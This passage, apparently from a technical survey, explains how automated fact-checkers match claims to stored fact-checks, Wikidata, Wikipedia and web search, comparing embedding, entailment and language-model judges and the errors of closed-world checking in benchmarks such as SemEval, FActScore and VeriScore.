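The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors equals 1 when they point the same way. Comparing embeddings is fast because the system can compute the vectors of all stored claims in advance. A reranker reads the new claim together with each candidate, which takes too long for a whole database but is practical for 50 or 100 entries.

### Scores for finding the right entry

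*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent test, a competition in which systems returned ten stored claims for each social media post. It measured success@10, the share of posts for which the ten included a claim that fact-checkers had linked to the post. In one track, which had 4,276 posts in ten languages, systems searched only claims in the language of the post. In the other, they searched a pool of 272,447 claims for 4,000 posts, covering 60 combinations of languages.

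| System | Within one language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Multilingual E5-Large (embeddings) | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| BM25 on English translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |

The average was 0.960, but difficulty varied widely by language. The best team scored 1.000 in Malay, with a pool of 686 claims, and 0.916 in English, with a pool of 145,287. Some matches recorded as failures may be correct, because fact-checkers link only a few posts to each article. The organizers found that many valid links were missing, especially between languages, so the gap between the two tracks may be smaller than it looks.

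CheckThat!, a yearly series of fact-checking competitions, set a related problem in 2026. Systems had to search a pool of 10,000 scientific papers, all described in English, for the one that a post refers to without linking to it (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). A system earned 1 point for ranking the right paper first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, with no points for a lower rank. The winning system, described in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.782 for English posts, 0.791 for French and 0.715 for German. It did no worse on French posts than on English ones, even though the papers were described in English. A weaker entry, described in *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), scored 0.596, 0.572 and 0.501 on the same three languages, in that order.

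### Why a shortlist is not a verdict

In both competitions, every test post has a right answer in the pool. In actual use, a claim may have no match, but the search still returns ten candidates. A checker therefore has to decide whether the closest entry is close enough to accept the claim, which ranking doesn't require. Success@10 also doesn't penalize wrong candidates, so a checker that accepted all ten would still score 0.96 while accepting up to nine wrong matches for every post.

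*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven open language models judge whether a retrieved claim is relevant to a post. Annotators labeled 16,000 pairs of posts and claims and found only 16% relevant. On the same pairs, the best macro F1, a score that gives the relevant and irrelevant classes equal weight, was 83% when the post and claim were in the same language and 81% when they were in different languages. Rejecting every pair would be right 84% of the time but would have a macro F1 of only about 46%.

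In about 65% of the 420 errors reviewed, the model had accepted a pair of texts because both were on the same topic, such as COVID-19 vaccines. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since the annotators agreed only moderately. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points to the same weakness. It traced 62 wrong results on claims for which the evidence existed. In 56 of them, the judging model had all the evidence and still gave the wrong verdict, while the search had lost the evidence in only two. For another 65 claims, the right answer was "not enough information". The system got these wrong far more often when the database held evidence for a related claim (15 of 26) than when it held nothing on the subject (1 of 39).

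### One stored sentence and five new claims

Suppose a database contains the sentence "Drug X is approved for adults", marked true. The license covers everyone aged 18 or over and nobody younger. The table compares three matching rules on five new claims. The cosine scores are invented, but they follow a pattern researchers have measured, in which small edits score high and full rewordings score lower.

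| New claim | In fact | Exact match | Cosine | Does the stored sentence entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "The regulator has cleared X for people aged 18 and over" | true | reject | 0.80 | yes |
| Negation: "Drug X is not approved for adults" | false | reject | 0.95 | no, it contradicts it |
| Changed number: "The regulator has cleared X for people aged 8 and over" | false | reject | 0.79 | neither |
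| Narrower: "Drug X is approved for adults over 65" | true | reject | 0.91 | yes |
| Broader: "Drug X is approved for adults and children" | false | reject | 0.93 | neither |

Exact matching makes no false acceptances but rejects both true claims. Embedding similarity depends on the threshold at which the checker accepts:

| Accept at or above | Claims accepted | False rejections | False acceptances |
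|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | none | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | negation, broader, narrower | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | all five | 0 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold removes the false rejections one by one but also causes the false claims to be accepted. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because the negation and the broader claim both score higher than either true claim.

Cosine similarity cannot show which of two claims is broader, even with a better embedding model, because cos(u, v) equals cos(v, u). If the database held "approved for adults and children" and the new claim were "approved for adults", the score would still be 0.93, although the new claim would now follow from the stored one.

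A stored sentence can entail a new claim without the new claim entailing the stored sentence. An ideal entailment test accepts the paraphrase and the narrower claim, rejects the negation, and marks the other two unknown, since approval for adults does not rule out approval for children. A closed-world checker would mark those two false, which happens to be correct here. If the checker required entailment in both directions, it would accept only sentences with exactly the same meaning and would wrongly reject the narrower claim.

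The result of an entailment test still depends on the interpretation of the stored sentence. If a drug's license excludes adults with kidney failure, a fact-checker might reasonably rate "approved for adults" true. A test that treats "adults" as "all adults" would then accept "approved for adults with kidney failure", a false claim that could lead to injury.

### Measured errors on negations, numbers and names

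Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses cosine thresholds to decide whether two texts mean the same. One deployed program, meant to raise an alarm when rewriting changed the meaning of an instruction, missed all 56 harmful edits in the test. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a cosine of 0.96, far above the program's threshold of 0.60. The program did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

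Frias also tested five thresholds, taken from existing software and vendor advice, on nine embedding setups and two tasks. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs classified correctly, ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

This happens because cosine similarity mainly tracks shared wording, and reversing an instruction usually changes only one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase higher roughly 80% to 90% of the time. Their vectors do carry information about meaning, but a fixed similarity threshold makes poor use of it on ordinary text. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition, and had only one annotator.

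Other tests had similar results. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most models failed to rate a paraphrase of a headline about polar bears and obesity above the headline's negation. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues tested 13 models on financial sentences and found that they generally struggle with numerical details, such as whether a market share grew by 2% or 20%.

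For retrieval, ignoring a negation can be an advantage. Magomere and colleagues count both "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and its negation as matches for the same fact-check, since it applies to both. Adding a negation lowered the retrieval score of one embedding model, sentence-t5-large, by 27 points, and that of a stronger model, NV-Embed-v2, by half a point. The researchers suggest that sentence-t5-large is sensitive to negation because it was trained on contradictory sentences. Magomere and colleagues also treat changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study" as an edit that leaves the fact-check applicable, although a checker that accepted the edited claim could endorse a false attribution. A system therefore needs one model that finds fact-checks despite such edits and a stricter one to judge the claim.

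### Entailment models and language model judges

The strict model could be a natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. It could also be a general language model prompted to judge. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared both with embeddings on the related task of checking a model's answer against the document it was supposed to use.

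Sinha set each threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers and counted how many faithful answers the detector also flagged. The main detector, which combined embeddings with an NLI score, flagged no faithful answers when the hallucinations were made by swapping answers between questions. When the errors came from real models, it flagged 100% of faithful answers in the HaluEval dataset, 88% in RAGTruth and 50% in WikiBio. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because only about 19 of the 238 texts were faithful.

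The next table shows how single methods perform on HaluEval. The last column applies these results to a model whose answers are faithful 90% of the time. A detector that flagged every answer would score 10% in that column.

| Method | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (BGE) | 94% | 100% | 9% |
| One NLI model | 94% | 100% | 9% |
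| Two NLI models combined | 93% | 57% | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% | 52% |

The judge is much better, though it did not have to catch 95% of hallucinations. It missed a third of them, so Sinha's conclusion that reasoning solves the task is too strong for this model. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch the same 67% would still flag about 78% of faithful answers. The NLI model's poor result may also reflect how Sinha used it. Each answer gets the score of its least supported sentence, so one misjudged sentence is enough to flag it.

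Frias found a different problem with NLI. A model that separated faithful from harmful edits fairly well on one set of texts, where it scored 0.83 (0.5 is chance), scored only 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session.

Recent systems give the judge more structure. *GauntletScore* (2026) splits a claim into parts and asks several independent models a narrow question about each part. It matches the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for checking claims against documents. The judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) follows written rules for evidence that nearly matches a claim. A passage that establishes only some of a claim's assertions counts as partial support, a figure for another year does not by itself refute a claim, and a passage about something else with the same name is irrelevant.

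*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models perform well on PolitiFact claims when they can consult a curated set of fact-checks. The claims came from PolitiFact's own archive, so the test provides little evidence of how models handle claims that nobody has checked.

### From a certain lookup to a probable one

If a claim exactly matches an entry on a correct list, the claim is true. A learned matcher can't guarantee this, because it accepts a claim whenever a model gives the claim and some entry a high enough score. A false claim can therefore pass even if every entry on the list is true, and developers have to estimate that risk from samples.

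The risk also grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the matcher wrongly accepts a false claim against any one candidate with probability e, and that these errors are independent. With k candidates, the chance of at least one false match is:

m = 1 − (1 − e)^k

If a false claim has a 2% chance of being wrongly matched to any one candidate, and errors are independent, its chance of passing is 2% with one candidate, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. Real errors are not independent, so the growth may be slower. Still, retrieving more candidates to avoid false rejections gives each false claim more chances to pass. With exact matching, adding correct entries never has this effect.

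Developers can attach a statistical guarantee to a learned matcher. Sinha used conformal prediction, which sets a detector's threshold from a sample of known hallucinations so that the detector catches, on average, at least a chosen share of future ones. On HaluEval, the detector caught 94.5% of hallucinations against a target of 95%, but it also flagged every faithful answer. The guarantee allows this because it limits only false acceptances.

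It also holds only if future claims resemble the sample. Frias tried to correct the cosine threshold for shared wording. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the texts used to fit the correction but 0.53, little better than chance, on texts from another session. A team that tested only on the texts it used for fitting would have missed this drop before deploying the checker.

Abstention can limit the damage. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and medical claims against a fixed collection and labels them "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". The system is designed on the principle that a wrong verdict is worse than none. It requires retrieved text to meet a minimum relevance score but has no calibrated measure of confidence. A relevance cutoff catches claims on subjects the collection doesn't cover. It is less likely to catch the near misses that caused 15 errors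 in 26 cases, because those entries are relevant.

### A list made mostly of false claims

The stored sentence about drug X was true, which is unusual for a fact-check database. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' had a verdict of True or Mostly True. A match is therefore usually a reason to reject the new claim, but the checker has to check the stored verdict before accepting or rejecting it.

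The direction of the entailment test depends on whether the database entry is true or false. A checker can accept claims that a true entry entails and reject claims that entail a false entry. Suppose the database marks "Drug X is approved for all children" as false. "Drug X is approved for people of all ages" entails that sentence, so it must also be false. "Drug X is approved for children over 12" follows from the stored sentence but could still be true. A checker that always tests in the same direction will misuse either the true entries or the false ones.

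The closed-world assumption does not suit a list of fact-checked claims either, and the only defensible verdict on a claim missing from the list is "unknown". If the checker accepted only claims that match a true entry, it would reject almost every true statement. If it treated the list as a complete record of falsehoods and accepted everything else, it would accept any falsehood not on the list.

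The false entries are still useful because they give an open-world checker the negative information it needs to answer "false". Some theorems about learning to detect errors also require labeled falsehoods.

These databases lack confirmation of true claims that people doubt. Wack and Warren studied posts on the social network X that users had asked its chatbot, Grok, to verify in early 2026. Grok called 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Grok makes mistakes, but in a sample, a second AI system agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Users of X's correction system, Community Notes, wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the study were accurate, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing under the posts.

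## True claims missing from Wikidata

Fact-check databases cover only claims that somebody thought worth disputing. A checker for ordinary statements, such as where a chemist was born or who employed her, needs a much broader list. An obvious candidate is Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) put its size at 1.62 billion statements about 113 million entities (people, cities, films and other things with their own entries). Each statement joins a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Argentina, capital, Buenos Aires).

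Despite its size, Wikidata lacks many of the true statements that language models make. The best evidence comes from GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases built entirely from the output of language models.

### Extracting a model's statements

Many tests ask a model for facts that a knowledge base already contains, so they cannot show what the base lacks. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) criticizes earlier tests for this, and for choosing mostly popular subjects. GPTKB instead lets the model choose what to state. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, describe the newest large version, GPTKB 2.0. It works as follows:

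1. A program gives GPT-5.1 the name and a short description of one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks for facts about him as subject–relation–object statements. The prompt suggests 25 to 50 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones.
2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether each object is a named entity, such as a city, or a plain value, such as a date.
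3. For each named entity, the program retrieves the five existing entries with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini picks a match, declares the entity new or answers "unsure".
4. GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of each new entity. GPT-5-mini then compares this with the descriptions of entries that have the same name, in case the earlier search missed a match.
5. The new entities become subjects, and the process repeats.

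The descriptions distinguish the city of Munich from the film *Munich*. They also reduce duplicates. When the program identified entities by name alone, the knowledge base listed 365 members of the eurozone. With the matching steps, it lists 30, but the eurozone has only 21. After 70 days and $6,992 in fees, GPTKB 2.0 had 38.4 million statements and 1.6 million entities.

### Web support for what Wikidata lacks

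One of the researchers compared 200 random statements with web pages and rated 94.5% true, 2.5% plausible, 1% implausible and 2% false. A statement was "true" if a page directly supported it, and "plausible" if the pages were consistent with it but none stated it. A second annotator labeled 100 of the statements and rated 90% true.

A language model with web search judged another 1,000 statements. The table compares its verdicts with those of the automatic judges for two earlier versions. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) and *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describe those versions.

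| Version | Source model | True | Plausible | Implausible or false | Entities missing from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 61% | 8% | 63% |
| GPTKB v1.5, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% | 57% |
| GPTKB 2.0, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 36.8% |

Counting "plausible" statements as true would give the 2024 version 92% and the 2025 version 80.5%, making the weaker model look better. "Plausible" often means only that a search found nothing decisive, and judges label such cases differently. On statements from GPTKB 2.0 without descriptions, Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed search queries, labeled none plausible and 19.9% false. Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote its own queries, labeled 19.2% plausible and 1.7% false.

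Part of the improvement between versions also comes from the judging. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the base's website, reports that the share of statements judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when the judge did not see the subject's description. The descriptions help a judge find the right subject, but GPT-5.1 wrote them, so they may also bias the judge in favor of that model's statements.

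Hu and colleagues looked up 1,000 random entities from GPTKB 2.0 in Wikidata, and 36.8% were missing. Of the missing entities, 90.5% were confirmed as real by web pages, another 4.9% were plausible, and 4.6% had no supporting evidence. A checker that rejected every entity without a Wikidata entry would therefore reject about 333 real entities in 1,000, along with about 35 unconfirmed ones.

Checking claims also requires knowing how many true *statements* Wikidata lacks, which none of the three GPTKB versions measured. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) counts them directly, but only among 76 model-generated facts. Wikidata contained 36 of these and lacked 13 (17%). One fact used a relation the checking program did not support. The other 26 failed because the lookup found the wrong entity, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play, and 24 of those facts were true. As with package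 names, faulty matching caused more false rejections than missing entries did.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of GPTKB 2.0's statements that Wikidata lacks. If Wikidata lacks an entity, it also lacks every statement about that entity. Missing entities account for 36.8% of all statements if they have as many statements each as the others, and for 12.7% if they have a quarter as many. If Wikidata also lacks 17% of the statements about the entities it does list, it lacks between 28% and 48% of all statements.

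If true statements are missing from Wikidata as often as other statements, a closed-world check against it would reject between 28% and 48% of the statements with web support, even with perfect matching. With 94.5% of statements true, a check that accepted 60% of the true statements and 2% of the false ones would be right in only about 12% of its rejections.

The 17% is the weakest part of the estimate. For Vannevar Bush, Hu and colleagues found that Wikidata lacked more than 10 of the 41 statements in the 2024 version, including one that gave the wrong number of children. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a web tool that builds such a base on a chosen topic. A researcher could get a better figure without another large extraction by comparing a sample of statements from that base with Wikidata.

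### Obscure subjects and relations with many values

Wikidata's coverage falls as subjects become more obscure. In the 2024 version of GPTKB, Wikidata had entries for little more than 20% of the entities ten steps away from Vannevar Bush, although about 70% of those entities were verifiable on the web. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar decline in GPTKB v1.5, while the share of true statements stayed near 75% at every distance. Because coverage falls while accuracy holds steady, a failed lookup is weaker evidence against a claim about an obscure subject.

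The figures for GPTKB 2.0 imply that Wikidata lacks about 39% of the entities that occur fewer than five times in the knowledge base, and even about 25% of those that occur five or more times.

An entity's Wikidata entry can also contain few statements. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, selected 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia, all with at least ten statements in Wikidata. Of these subjects, 62% had fewer than 20 statements, and only 5% had 50 or more. When GPT-5.4 wrote down what it could about a sample of them, it reproduced less of the reference material for the subjects with the fewest statements than for those with the most (24% against 39%), but Wikipedia and web passages supported almost the same share of what it wrote about each group (76% against 79%).

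Wikidata's coverage also varies by relation. In *GOFAI meets Generative AI*, Wikidata confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years but none of nine claims about who had influenced whom. A person has only one birth year, so a single entry completes that part of the record, but the same person may have had six employers, and a record that lists one of them looks just as complete to the next visitor. *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (2023) reports many missing values for another relation that can have several values, the components of chemical compounds.

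Some claims have no matching relation in Wikidata. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found no Wikidata relation for hobbies or art styles, although GPTKB had 24,000 statements about hobbies alone. GPTKB 2.0 contains relations as specific as "distanceToDresden", with the value 75 km for Chemnitz. A checker could confirm that claim from the coordinates of the two cities, but not by looking up the relation.

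### Declaring which parts are complete

In *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose use microwave ovens to show the problem with relying on an incomplete graph. An answer limited to the graph's contents may say that microwaves reheat food but omit that they also cook simple meals. Dolci and colleagues propose searching several graphs, using a language model to infer missing links, and adding the verdict "uncertain". They would also give each unverifiable claim a plausibility score based on its similarity to facts in the graph.

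They have not yet tested this design, and the score could favor the most common kind of error. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 statements from GPTKB v1.5 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. One statement names William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, although he represented the 17th. Such a statement closely resembles a true one. Inferring missing links with a language model carries a similar risk, because the model may add the same errors that the graph is used to detect.

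Researchers in knowledge representation have developed repairs that instead record where a base is complete, or which claims are false. Take an invented chemist, Ada Holm:

| Relation | In the base | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Bergen | Bergen |
| Employer | University of Oslo | University of Oslo, Lyse Paints |
| Child | blank | Ida |
| Award | blank | none |

A completeness statement is a declaration that the base contains every fact of a certain kind. Amihai Motro proposed such statements for databases in 1989, and Alon Levy worked out in 1996 when they guarantee a complete answer to a query. Suppose the base has a completeness statement for winners of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The checker can then reject the claim that Holm won it. It can also reject the claim that she is "a Nobel-winning chemist who worked for Lyse Paints", even though the employer list is incomplete,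 because one necessary part is false. The method fails if Holm wins next year and nobody updates the list, unless the statement covers only winners up to a stated year.

With a local closed world, the checker applies the closed-world rule to chosen parts of the knowledge base and answers "unknown" elsewhere. A designer might apply the rule to all birthplaces and children because editors usually fill them in. The checker then correctly rejects "Holm was born in Stavanger". But it also rejects the true claim that she has a child called Ida, because it treats the blank entry for children as "no children".

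Under the partial completeness assumption, if the base lists at least one value of a relation for a subject, the checker treats that list as complete. If the base lists none, the checker returns "unknown". This rejects Stavanger, because the base lists Bergen, and leaves Ida undecided. The assumption fails for employers. The base lists the University of Oslo for Holm, so the checker wrongly rejects the claim that Holm worked for Lyse Paints.

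The assumption comes from rule mining, where programs search a knowledge base for patterns such as "married people live in the same city". Scoring a rule requires counterexamples, but the base may hold only positive facts. Suppose the rule predicts a home city for 100 people, and the base lists the predicted city for 40 of them, only a different city for 10, and no city for 50.

closed-world confidence = 40 / 100 = 40%

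partial-completeness confidence = 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

The closed-world score counts the 50 blanks as errors, while the other score leaves them out. When scoring a rule, a few wrong counterexamples only shift the score, but in a claim checker each one leads to the rejection of a true claim.

The most direct repair is to store negative facts. If an editor records that Holm never worked for NASA, the checker can reject the claim that she did without assuming that her record is complete. But it can't reject the claim that she was born in Stavanger unless someone has also recorded that she wasn't. Since negative facts far outnumber positive ones, editors would have to focus on errors that people are likely to make, such as the belief that Stephen Hawking won a Nobel Prize. Fact-check databases already do this for public controversies.

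The table gives the verdict under each rule, with false rejections marked "wrong".

| Claim about Holm | In fact | Closed world everywhere | Nobel list complete | Birthplaces and children closed | Partial completeness | NASA negative stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Stavanger | false | false | unknown | false | false | unknown |
| Worked for Lyse Paints | true | false (wrong) | unknown | unknown | false (wrong) | unknown |
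| Won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | false | false | false | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Has a child called Ida | true | false (wrong) | unknown | false (wrong) | unknown | unknown |
| Worked for NASA | false | false | unknown | unknown | false | false |

A designer can choose a repair for each relation separately. If the checker applies partial completeness only to birthplaces and has a complete Nobel list and the stored fact about NASA, it rejects all three false claims and returns "unknown" for both true ones. The open-world rule alone would reject only the claim about NASA.

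Somebody has to write and maintain these declarations, and GPTKB 2.0 alone has 207,633 relations. Counts can reduce this work. If a record gives the number of children as two and names two, the list is probably complete. But if the record wrongly gives the number as one and names one child, the checker will reject a true claim about a second. GPTKB's error about Vannevar Bush's children shows the risk of taking such counts from a language model.

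Declarations also make a rejection easier to dispute. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that automated checkers generally return a verdict without a separate, checkable record of its grounds. When a checker rejects a claim because a list was declared complete, that record could be the declaration, with its date and author. A reader who knows of Holm's second employer could then see that the checker had assumed its list of employers was complete.

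### Unlisted claims and new claims

Hu and colleagues call an entity "novel" if Wikidata lacks it, but web pages already describe nine out of ten such entities. Similarly, if an old company newsletter mentioned Holm's job at Lyse Paints, a checker that searched beyond Wikidata could confirm the unlisted claim.

A short web search may leave a claim "unknown" even when there is evidence for it further down the results. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 20 web documents for each subject and estimated that these held only 41% of the information in a collection of up to 200.

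A claim that is new to everyone has no published evidence to support it. Suppose a model analyzes telescope images and correctly reports a comet that no one has seen before. No Wikidata entry, web page or archive mentions it. The comet could at best count as "plausible" under the web check used for GPTKB, so GPTKB's figures for true statements don't measure how often models make correct discoveries.

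A search for an invented comet would also find nothing, and models do describe things that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 about 100 nonexistent entities, such as a Dresden underground railway. GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43. A closed-world checker would reject claims about these inventions and about the real comet, while an open-world checker would label them all "unknown".

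More searching can't distinguish a real discovery from a made-up one until somebody publishes evidence. To confirm the comet, astronomers would have to examine the images and observe the same part of the sky again. A new mathematical theorem is an exception, because a program can check its proof without finding the theorem on any list.

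## Scoring long answers against Wikipedia and the web

A model that writes a biography makes dozens of claims, and many of them fit none of Wikidata's relations. Researchers therefore check long answers against ordinary text. Some use a fixed corpus, usually Wikipedia, and others use whatever a search engine returns. Researchers who use a fixed corpus tend to reject more true claims, while those who use open search can accept errors circulating on the web.

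### Wikipedia as the only source

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for these tests. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia articles and split each text into single claims, which they call atomic facts. Annotators compared the relevant facts with the English Wikipedia and labeled each one "supported" or "not supported". The score of a text is:

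FActScore = supported facts / all facts

A system's score is the average over the texts it did not decline to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. When two annotators labeled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

Human checking cost about $4 per text, so the researchers also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from the person's article and asks a language model whether each fact is true. The best variant's score for ChatGPT was within 0.4 points of the human score. Its individual verdicts were much less reliable, with an F1 of 70.5% for finding unsupported facts. False acceptances and false rejections therefore probably canceled out in the overall score.

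"Not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it has no evidence about. A true claim that is missing from Wikipedia therefore counts as an error, as it does under the closed-world rule. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. Three were true, including one that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. Because the sample is so small, the real share of true claims could be from about 2% to 27%.

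Annotators also drew conclusions from gaps in the articles. Of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, annotators counted seven as errors only after reading the entire page, often because the page lacked something it should have mentioned. One was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, although neither article mentions the other, and another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. The gap is fairly strong evidence against Faye's role because film articles usually list the cast, but it is weak evidence against Kang's donations because an encyclopedia may well leave them out. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a test of how language models handle such gaps, allows a missing fact to count as a "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question.

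ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A score with two labels can't show how much of this drop comes from thin Wikipedia articles. *LLMpedia*, which adds the label "insufficient", found a similar decline in articles by GPT-5-mini. Wikipedia supported 85% of the claims in articles two links away from the starting subject, but only 56% in those six links away. The share it contradicted stayed at about 1%, while the share with insufficient evidence rose from 14% to 43%.

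### Searching the web for each claim

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks answers against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into individual facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. It then sends search queries for each remaining fact and judges whether the results support it.

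*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found SAFE slow and indiscriminate. Processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4, and the prompt templates for the rewriting and the relevance check alone cost about $1.70. SAFE extracted statements that nobody can check, such as "I am 1000% better". It also split one sentence about the museum Longwood House into four overlapping claims, which gave that sentence extra weight in the score. Its relevance check also removed some verifiable claims.

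The VeriScore method extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence with its neighbors, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query, and a model compares the claim with the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons.

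Annotators also checked 320 claims against the search results and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims under the label "unsupported". Only 9 of the 144 claims in that group (6%) conflicted with the evidence. Open search can therefore lead to the same closed-world verdict as a fixed corpus.

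Later systems mainly make scoring more efficient. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore does this by training a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and verify all claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips the search when the model is confident enough about a claim. *EAVer* (2026) does this too, and also groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse. A verdict without a search depends on the model's memory, which may contain the same error as the answer.

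The older designs remain in use with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact with GPT-5.4.

### Six facts about one chemist

Suppose Ada Holm, the invented chemist from the Wikidata example, has a Wikipedia article, and a model writes six facts about her. In the table, we assume that the judging model makes no mistakes and the search engine finds every relevant page.

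| Fact | In fact | FActScore | SAFE or VeriScore | Three labels, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm is a chemist | true, in the article | supported | supported | supported |
| She was born in Bergen | true, in the article | supported | supported | supported |
| She worked at the University of Oslo | true, in the article | supported | supported | supported |
| She worked for Lyse Paints | true, only in a local newspaper | not supported (wrong) | supported | insufficient |
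| She was born in 1962 | false, the article gives 1952 | not supported | not supported | refuted |
| She won a national science medal | false, but on several websites | not supported | supported (wrong) | insufficient |
| Share supported | 67% true | 50% | 83% | 50% |

If the search engine misses the newspaper, SAFE and VeriScore also reject the claim about the job at Lyse Paints. Their score is then 67%, which matches the true share only because they wrongly reject one claim and wrongly accept another. If the biography also contained an opinion, such as "Holm inspired a generation", VeriScore would drop it, while SAFE might extract it and count it as unsupported.

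### The same claims with different evidence

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked the same biography claims against both kinds of evidence. The biographies, 489 per model, came from Llama 3.1 8B and five versions of it trained to be more factual. One check used VeriScore's web search and the other used passages from the subject's Wikipedia article, with the same model as judge. For the untrained model, the two checks gave the same verdict on 73% of claims. Together with the average number of supported claims, this implies roughly the following counts per biography:

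| | Article supports the claim | Article does not |
|---|---|---|
| Web search supports the claim | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Web search does not | 0.5 | 15.1 |

The verdict on about 27% of claims differed between web search and the Wikipedia article, and in more than nine out of ten of these cases only the web supported the claim. Average precision, the share of a biography's claims that the evidence supports, was 35% with web search and 14% with Wikipedia.

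Changing the evidence also changed the ranking. Two of the trained versions scored below the untrained model on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia, where one of the leads was statistically significant. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a training method depending on which source they used.

The judge saw only short passages found by keyword search, so the Wikipedia article may have contained some of the claims marked "unsupported". Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 78% of the "unsupported" verdicts based on Wikipedia. For web search, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones, so VeriScore also rejected some claims that its own search results supported. The researchers judged only whether the evidence supported each claim, so accepting a false claim that several websites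 repeat would count as a correct verdict.

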